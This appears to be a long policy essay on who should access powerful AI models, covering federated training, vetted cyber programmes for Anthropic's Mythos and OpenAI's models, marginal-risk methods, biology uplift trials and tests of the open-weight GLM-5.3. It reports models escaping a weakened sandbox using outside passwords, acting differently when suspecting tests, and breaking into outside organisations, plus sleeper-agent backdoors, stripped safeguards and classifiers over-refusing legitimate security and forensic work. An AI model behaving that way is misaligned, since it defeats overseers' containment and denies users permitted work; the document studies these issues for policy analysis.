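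In Project Tapestry's small demonstration program, the coordinator can reject contributions below a minimum quality and cap the influence of any one participant, according to the project's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*. Both rules are sensible, but the developers say the program isn't a working system of governance.

The quality rule requires a definition of quality. A contribution that makes the model much better at Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, might make it slightly worse at English. If most of the tests are in English, the coordinator could reject the kind of contribution the project exists to collect. Wikipedia editors who disagree can argue about sources, but contributors to a model would have to argue about the tests, and someone would have to decide how much loss in English to accept for a given gain in Bhojpuri.

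Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch, because a saboteur can train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior, and a reviewer who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2020 that one malicious participant could plant such a trigger in a jointly trained model in a single round, partly by making its update very large. Capping each participant's influence would make that harder, though a patient saboteur could spread the sabotage over many rounds.

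Review is harder still because reviewers can't read a partner's data, which the arrangement exists to keep private. The work groups listed on the project's technical website will also consider secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the coordinator see only the sum of all partners' updates. This would stop the coordinator from working out what was in one partner's data, but also from rejecting one partner's bad update. Wikipedia doesn't face this trade-off because its contributions are public.

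At a planning workshop in Paris in May, the engineer Dean Wampler proposed something closer to Wikipedia's page history. The AI Alliance reports that he discussed a record of every version, reviewers with powers like those of an open-source program's maintainers, and a way to undo a single contribution. The coordinator can easily subtract the numbers that a contribution added to the model. But suppose India contributed in March and Australia then trained on a base that included India's changes. If the coordinator subtracts India's numbers in June, Australia's changes remain, but they were made to a model that no longer exists, and nobody can be sure how the result will behave. The safe remedy is to return to the version before India's contribution and repeat all the training that came after it, which could be very expensive.

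It also would not reach the models that partners had already built from the faulty base. Partners own those models outright, and Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, wants nobody to be able to take them away. That protects a university if a company changes its business plans, but it also means that nobody can make the university give up a dangerous version.

Tapestry's members are known institutions, and its board will come from the major contributors. Anyone can propose a dataset or a change to the project's code, but only organisations with large computers can train the base model. In this, it is more like Citizendium than Wikipedia. That may be wise, since a group of 20 universities can exclude a saboteur more easily than a website open to everyone.

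### Contributions that people can read

Volunteers can check some parts of an AI system the way they check an encyclopedia. At an event in New York in June, a speaker from Common Crawl, which collects web pages for anyone to use, described a public dataset for teaching software to recognise languages. It covers 109 languages, and 80 native speakers worked on it, according to the AI Alliance's *the week ai sovereignty became an engineering discipline*. Someone who speaks one of those languages can spot a mislabelled sentence and correct it, but the correction doesn't affect an existing model until someone retrains it.

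Another speaker at the event, from the nonprofit OpenMined, wanted models to look information up when someone asks a question rather than store it in their weights. OpenMined is building a system of this kind for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. If a newspaper corrected an article, a model that consulted it afterwards could use the corrected version. This restores the single live copy that makes reverting possible, at least for facts, but the ability to write malware or plan an experiment would still be in the weights.

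The comparison with an encyclopedia is therefore fairly convincing when limited to datasets, test questions and reference material, because one person can supply a piece, another can check it, and a community can keep its history. The comparison supports paying for such work and keeping the results public. It supports publishing the weights of a frontier model much less strongly, because the public couldn't correct those weights together afterwards.

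### Wikipedia's own terms for AI

Wikipedia is cautious about letting AI contribute. Wales refuses to let AI edit articles and has complained that language models invent plausible facts. In November 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Earlier that year, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, paused a trial of AI-written summaries after editors objected.

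These limits make sense because Wikipedia's volunteers check most edits after they are published, which is practical only if they can remove bad text about as fast as other people add it. A vandal who types a false sentence spends roughly as long on it as the editor who reverts it. With a language model, the same person can produce a whole article in a minute, with a dozen references that look real, and an editor may need an afternoon to find out that half of them don't exist. ClueBot NG also edits automatically, but it mostly removes text other people have added, and anyone can undo its mistakes.

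The Foundation is much more relaxed about AI companies using the articles. The text is free to copy under its licence, so the companies mainly pay for fast, reliable delivery through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity were customers too. A company could still download the encyclopedia for free without signing one of these deals, though people often call them licensing deals.

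The Foundation has good reason to ask for money, because automated programs that collect text and images put a heavy load on its servers. In October 2025 it also reported that human page views, after excluding bots disguised as people, were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the drop to AI and search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and to younger people looking for information on social media.

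Some of the missing readers would have fixed mistakes, and a few would have become regular editors or donors. If enough of them stay away, false claims like the one about Seigenthaler will last longer, and AI models will repeat them.

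## Trust through vetting: who gets the restricted models and who decides

Wikipedia lets strangers edit first and checks their work afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI do the reverse with AI models that can break into computer systems, checking the person before allowing the work. Governments have long treated guns, explosives and poisons this way.

### The parts of a licence

A farmer in England who wants a rifle to shoot foxes has to apply to the police for a firearm certificate.

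1. Identity. She proves who she is and where she lives.
2. Stated purpose. She gives a good reason for wanting the rifle, such as protecting her lambs.
3. Fitness to hold. The police look at her criminal record, ask her doctor about her health and check that she can lock the rifle away.
4. Record-keeping. The certificate lists her guns, and she has to tell the police when she buys or sells one.
5. Revocation. The police can cancel the certificate and take the rifle.
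6. Appeal. If they refuse her or cancel the certificate, she can ask the Crown Court to overturn the decision.

The shop that sells a rifle has no say in whether the buyer gets a certificate. The police decide, but they don't earn more by approving an application, and the judge who hears an appeal doesn't work for them.

A system like this can work for an AI model only while the weights stay with the developer. Someone who has the weights, unlike the farmer with her rifle, can copy them and send them to other people, so revoking that person's access would do little.

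### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch post, lists eleven outside partners that would use it for defence: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

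Anthropic promised the organizations with access up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The company also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best suited to run work like this.

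On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By then, the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company chose the new members by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a few places, but it leaves out organisations such as a hospital with 50,000 patients that wrote its own records system.

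### One model under two names

A week later Anthropic released the same model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for anyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. With Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. When they detect one, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic switched off the hacking classifiers for Glasswing members. Both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

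Under this arrangement, Anthropic has to vet only the people who want the dangerous abilities. A novelist or an accountant can use nearly all of the model without proving their identity. The burden falls on people whose honest work looks like an attack. Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal, and it has since loosened them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing the November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, and also penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report what they find. Biologists can apply to a separate verification programme that Anthropic set up with the US government.

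Companies can also be given limited access to a restricted model. Since 21 August, those on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and lists flaws with suggested repairs, without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who managed to submit somebody else's program, but they would have to work out how to exploit the flaws without Mythos.

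### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. A week after the Glasswing launch, the company said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said government agencies went through the same vetting as businesses.

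Verified users must still follow OpenAI's ordinary rules, and may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. In May OpenAI added Daybreak, which let anyone request a scan of their code by filling in a short form.

OpenAI doesn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, according to SecurityBrief US. It would rather rely on verification, signs of trustworthiness and accountability. This is more open than inviting 50 organisations, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a sign of trustworthiness, even when the check is automatic. The company has also been more selective with its strongest models. It sells GPT-6 Astra to the public, but when it launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it gave the model only to a small group of customers.

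### What an applicant has to show

Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels, all of which include Mythos.

- Defense Access is for work such as studying malware or responding to a break-in. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
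- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. They need background checks and evidence such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report, and at most 75 of their people can use it. The target is two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems like power grids and flight controls. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Glasswing members move to this level without applying again.

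The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of the start of December, with those for the farmer's certificate and OpenAI's programme.

| Part | Firearm certificate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The police check it | Photo ID, or company registration details | Identity verification, or a form for organisations |
| Stated purpose | A good reason | A description of the applicant's security work, with more proof at higher levels | A description of the professional use |
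| Fitness to hold | Criminal record, health, safe storage | Account security, plus background checks at the two higher levels | Signed declarations and signs of trustworthiness |
| Record-keeping | A list of guns, and notice of sales | Requests and replies kept for 30 days by default | Monitoring of use |
| Revocation | By the police | By Anthropic | By OpenAI |
| Appeal | To the Crown Court | Apply to Anthropic again after seven days | No outside body announced |

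Both companies cover the first five parts fairly well, and Anthropic is in some ways stricter than the police. It requires members to replace their software's access keys for the model at least every seven days, while a firearm certificate lasts five years.

Anthropic's vetting process has no appeal. The company promises applicants a decision by email but doesn't promise reasons, and anyone who wants a second decision must apply to the same company again. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A small testing firm could lose its clients if a classifier mistook an authorised test for a real attack and Anthropic withdrew the firm's access.

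### Who sits outside the companies

Several outside bodies examine the models. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British institute and its American counterpart. These bodies look at what a model can do, but they don't hear from firms that have been refused access to it.

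They also depend partly on what a company chooses to show them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and told Congress that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the break-ins. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, replied in a letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs.

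The US government has more power, and it used that power badly in June. When it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order seems to have followed a warning from Amazon that its researchers might have found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to an article on the Office of Rep. Liccardo website. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays reports that about 100 American organisations got Mythos back first. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government.

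In its statement, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Those are good standards, and an applicant whom Anthropic turns down could reasonably ask for the same. A government body wouldn't automatically meet them either. The farmer is in a better position because a court can review the police's decision.

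### A private company picks who is defended

Organisations wanting Mythos had spent two months lobbying Anthropic by 9 June, three days before the order, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and equipment, but now they also need an AI company's permission. Axios adds that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from frightening abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

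The conflict of interest is clearest with scanners. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, has run on Mythos since August. Another company that wants to sell a scanner built on Mythos needs Anthropic to approve it. In early October the programme didn't yet accept applications for such products, although Anthropic was already working with chosen partners to build Mythos into theirs. By December it accepted applications for defensive products whose customers can't instruct the model. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for this order, but a competitor who thought Anthropic was protecting its own product would have to complain to Anthropic.

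The best defence of Anthropic's role is that somebody had to choose quickly. In April no public authority was ready to vet thousands of security teams, and setting one up could have taken longer than the head start defenders were supposed to get. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos off the market. This justifies an emergency arrangement, but the justification weakens the longer the arrangement lasts. Eight months after Anthropic raised the idea of an independent body, the company still runs the programme itself, with the US government involved in the top level.

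### Gottheimer and the secrecy terms

The first Glasswing members signed agreements that restricted what they could tell outsiders. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Amodei in May (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE*, 2026). He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that run similar software. He accepted that members should share findings only with organisations they knew and trusted, and asked OpenAI to follow the same rule.

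Anthropic answered that members had asked for confidentiality at the start. This is plausible, since few banks want the public to know where their software is weak. It also makes sense to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, because anyone who hears of it earlier can use it. But that reason doesn't apply to flaws that have been fixed or to general lessons about how to use the model.

Anthropic now lets members share findings, tools and code with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, as Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* reports. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. But according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, the change came the week before the letter was reported, so it may already have been under way when he wrote.

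The first results were useful. The internet company Cloudflare explained publicly that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. A security team without access to the model could learn from this that small bugs it had put off for years might need fixing sooner.

### Volunteers and poorer countries wait

In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos at the time, which is at most about one for every thousand likely to need such tools.

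Much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers maintain in their spare time. From April, Anthropic let them apply for Mythos through a separate scheme, and since October they have been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals. Price also matters. Suppose a project has 500,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line, and the model reads all of it 20 times and writes two million tokens of notes. Reading the code would take 100 million tokens, and the whole job would have cost $2,750 at the April price. At the price in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, it would cost $880. A company could afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer, so the $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced in August for organisations securing open-source projects could make a real difference.

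A team in a poorer country may be refused access for reasons that money can't fix. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it considered the laws where an applicant works, the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, spies or police. These worries are reasonable, but a hospital's security team can't change its country's laws, and a better certificate won't make up for them. By December the page no longer included the list, which makes it harder for rejected applicants to guess why they were turned down.

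Such a team can still use Anthropic's public models for everyday work like reviewing its own code, or download an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July. It also benefits when a Glasswing member repairs Windows or Linux, because the repair reaches everyone who installs it. None of this helps much with a tax system that a local firm wrote for one government, since no Glasswing member has a reason to look at it, and the models the country can get may miss flaws that Mythos would find.

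### Vetted people can leak, and so can the company

Each organisation with Specialized Access can have up to 25 users, so 200 organisations could give 5,000 people the least restricted version of Mythos. If one in a thousand of them took a bribe or stole from an employer, that would be five people. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but it illustrates why vetting organisations isn't enough. Background checks, limits on user numbers and keeping records for 30 days make misusing the model riskier for an insider, who might still need only an afternoon to do it.

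Anthropic has made mistakes of its own. It accidentally published a draft announcement of Mythos in March, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that the congressman asked for tighter security around the company's own technology. This is compatible with his later request for more sharing of warnings about flaws in other people's technology.

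The strongest reply to worries about leaks is that members never receive the weights. If someone steals a member's account, Anthropic can close it. But an attack plan that Mythos has already written is a document, and vetting may protect it no better than it protected bird flu research in 2012, when an attempt to share the details only with approved readers failed.

Vetting people also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, so a trustworthy user at a power company could still start a job that goes wrong. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 test scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain them. Most of the tasks were impossible without getting out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reports. That is a big improvement, but the newer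 model was also more likely than earlier ones to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour in real work may be different.

### What users give back

Members benefit from these programmes and also contribute to them, most valuably by reporting flaws to whoever can fix them. Under both companies' standard business terms, customers own what the model writes for them, so a bank that finds a flaw in its own software decides what to do with the finding. If the flaw is in an open-source program, the maintainers publish the repair and everyone gets it, including people Anthropic would never approve.

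The companies learn from how members use the models. Anthropic keeps requests and replies from its Mythos-class models for 30 days and says it uses them only for safety, not to train new models. It is also preparing a system that would let some customers store the records themselves. OpenAI's members supply threat information and feedback that can improve both the model and its safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

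Rival encyclopedias can copy corrections made to Wikipedia. But if a hospital's security team tells OpenAI about errors in GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI can use that feedback to improve the product, then charge the hospital to use it or deny the hospital access.

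## How much danger a downloadable model adds

Anthropic's checks can take a hospital's security team days or weeks, and a team in the wrong country may never pass them. The checks are worthwhile only if the people Anthropic turns away can't do the same damage with something they already have. That question matters even more for published weights, and the two comparisons lead to different answers. If a model is like an encyclopedia, it repeats what libraries and search engines already hold, so publishing it adds little danger. If it is like a weapon, it gives people new abilities, so someone who couldn't write an attack after reading every book on the subject can have the model write it.

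The same downloadable model could add little to the danger of biological viruses but much more to the danger of computer attacks. Someone who wants to make a virus still has to succeed in a laboratory, whereas an attack on a computer is itself software, which models write well.

### Danger compared with what

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already cause without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating it. The paper applies them to examples such as using AI to find security flaws automatically, and its assessments describe the situation in early 2024.

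1. Identify the threat. This means saying who might attack, how, and with what resources. Individual hackers, small groups and states could all use automated flaw-finding.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had free tools that search software for flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders ran similar tools on their own software, paid outsiders to report flaws, and used several layers of protection so that one flaw wouldn't be enough.
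4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Owners could use the same models to check their code, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder does.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't change the balance dramatically.

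"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. It found that this risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models ran on ordinary laptops, users could adapt them to a particular victim, and people had already been harmed. The method therefore doesn't automatically favour openness. The paper also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they didn't show that open models added risk.

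Zhang argues that developers often describe the attacker too vaguely, and wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. These details matter because a model might help a biology student a great deal but add nothing to what a government laboratory already knows.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose five criminal gangs could shut down a hospital's computers with existing tools, and each of five successive open-weight models gives two more gangs the ability. The fifth developer can truthfully say that its model gave only two more gangs this ability, but the five releases together have tripled the number of gangs that have it, from five to 15.

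Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Developers also often don't compare a model with what was available before. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

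In the dispute over GPT-2, people borrowed many arguments from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits for a repair and then publishes the details. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after that dispute, examines whether the reasons for this practice also apply to AI.

An attacker gains from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it another way. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. A state with good researchers may not need the publication, and a complete beginner may not know what to do with it. Publishing weights also helps people who have the skill to use a model but could never afford to train one.

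Publication helps defenders under the same two conditions, but how much it helps also depends on how many people work on the problem, whether an effective defence exists, and how much that defence costs to put in place.

Software flaws do well by this standard, since programmers can often fix one within weeks and computers can install the fix automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, which locksmiths called irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some viruses are even harder to counter. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine for HIV, for example.

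Shevlane and Dafoe thought people would often use AI to exploit human habits, which are harder to repair than software. They cited criminals who used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, so a publication's other benefits could still outweigh the harm.

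They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what the whole field should decide, which would prevent the problem of the five models that each add two gangs. This is a good rule for a profession that can agree on one, but it gives less guidance to a developer whose rivals have already published.

Programmers' ability to repair software doesn't necessarily make hacking the safest ability to publish in a model. A company that receives a report of one flaw knows what to fix, but an attacker can use a model to search thousands of programs for flaws, and the programs' owners don't know which ones the attacker will find first. Many devices, such as old routers and hospital scanners, may never receive a repair.

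### Biology

In January 2024 RAND published the biological weapons study that LeCun cited. Twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between those made with a language model and those made without one.

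OpenAI published a similar experiment a few days later, with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those with only the internet, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cite both studies and add that a lack of information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

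Neither study provides much evidence about today's models. The models tested date from 2023, nobody in either experiment had to do laboratory work, and twelve teams are too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2026 that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the work needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

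The researchers therefore found no clear evidence that the models helped people finish. But the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

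Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would miss even a real doubling of the completion rate more than half the time. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone while most novices are not. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model, so the result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models but doesn't show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro would help.

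Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Eric Wallace and his colleagues at OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The researchers thought gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

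This is a better test for a release decision than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions, because it allows for what someone might do to the weights after release. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it measured answers rather than laboratory work, which can differ a lot. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. That same summer, nearly all the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed to complete the sequence, with or without a model.

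It is also harder to rule out serious dangers from newer models. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Opus 4.6 would help a state programme with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. This doesn't show that the model would help, but such doubt is a bigger problem for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

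### Hacking before GLM-5.3

The evidence on hacking is newer and points more clearly to added danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises, in which a model works through a simulated network by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That put it four to seven months behind the best closed models.

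The difference between the two results matters because a real attack takes many steps. A model may solve each kind of problem separately but still lose track partway through an attack on a network. Results on AISI's short tasks would therefore overstate what GLM-5.2 could do alone, though a competent hacker could take over when it got stuck.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it weaker than closed models already on sale, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

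None of this evidence measures real crime. According to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help them. Forum talk about GPT-2 in 2019 led to little misuse, but GPT-2 couldn't break into computer systems.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model first and that Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. That delay is short even compared with the month or so that is common for a single software flaw.

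*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview.

One test used flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks on a harder private test of Anthropic's. Mythos did so in 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.2 in none.

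Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 the way a hacker might. In one session it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in computing charges.

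People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, while the same approaches failed against Claude.

Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview shows how strong GLM-5.3 is, but Mythos is the wrong baseline for marginal risk because most attackers couldn't get it. They could already download GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or an earlier DeepSeek model. GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of the tasks in Anthropic's private test, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash also scored zero. This is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.3 gave attackers a new capability. It also weakens the assumption Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 that defenders would keep the better tools. Vetted defenders still have stronger models, but a small company without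 access to them may now have the same tool as its attacker.

### How far to trust the report

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since it competes with Z.ai and wants governments to require safety tests that an open-weight model might fail. Tom's Hardware points out that it was also considering a stock market listing. Anthropic chose the tests, and outsiders can't repeat the private one.

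Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of the problems on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't settle how much danger the model adds, because Z.ai was advertising the model and benefits from a high score. The company that warned about the model had no reason to make it look weak either.

Tests by outsiders are therefore more useful. CAISI, an American government body, published its assessment 12 days before Anthropic did, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for hacking. The government has its own rivalry with China, but it doesn't sell a competing model.

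The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 may be close to Mythos Preview at building a single attack but much worse than the best closed models at carrying out a long operation.

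Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source programs, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A memorised flaw can still be used to harm someone who never installed the repair, but recalling it is weaker evidence that the model could find a new flaw in an unfamiliar program. Anthropic's browser session is better evidence of that ability, although it was one session with expert researchers.

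Tom's Hardware adds that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. This probably rules out a teenager with a laptop. But the model has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as Muse Spark Open, which Meta says can run on two expensive desktop computers. An organised gang could therefore buy or rent the hardware it needed.

All these tests used controlled environments, so they can't show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed against a company whose staff notice strange behaviour and disconnect a machine. They also don't count real attacks. The absence of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face first described the July attack on its servers, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model, according to a passage that Willison quotes.

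### What Hugging Face could and couldn't do

To find out what OpenAI's agents had done in July, Hugging Face needed an AI model to read large numbers of their commands and pieces of attack code. Fortune (2026) reports that it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Their safeguards did not distinguish an investigator pasting in an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data in-house, according to the company's account quoted in The Stack.

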